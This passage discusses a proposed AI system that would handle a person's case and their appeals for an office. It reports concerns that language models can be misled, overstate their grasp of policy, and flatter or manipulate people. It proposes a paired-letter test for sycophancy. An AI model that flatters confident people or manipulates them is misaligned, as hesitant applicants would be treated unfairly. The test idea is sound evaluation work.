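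Narayanan imagines a more ambitious system that would deal with a person throughout a case, remember earlier conversations, explain its decisions, handle some appeals and pass unfamiliar problems to a human. In August 2025 he thought this was not close, because language models could go wrong when someone tried to mislead them, sound as if they understood a policy better than they did, and flatter or manipulate people. Models have become much more capable since then, which probably helps most with understanding the policy. Flattery would be a serious fault in a system that hears appeals, because a model that gives way to confident people will treat hesitant ones unfairly. The office could test for this by writing the same facts in a confident letter and a hesitant one, and comparing how often each succeeds.
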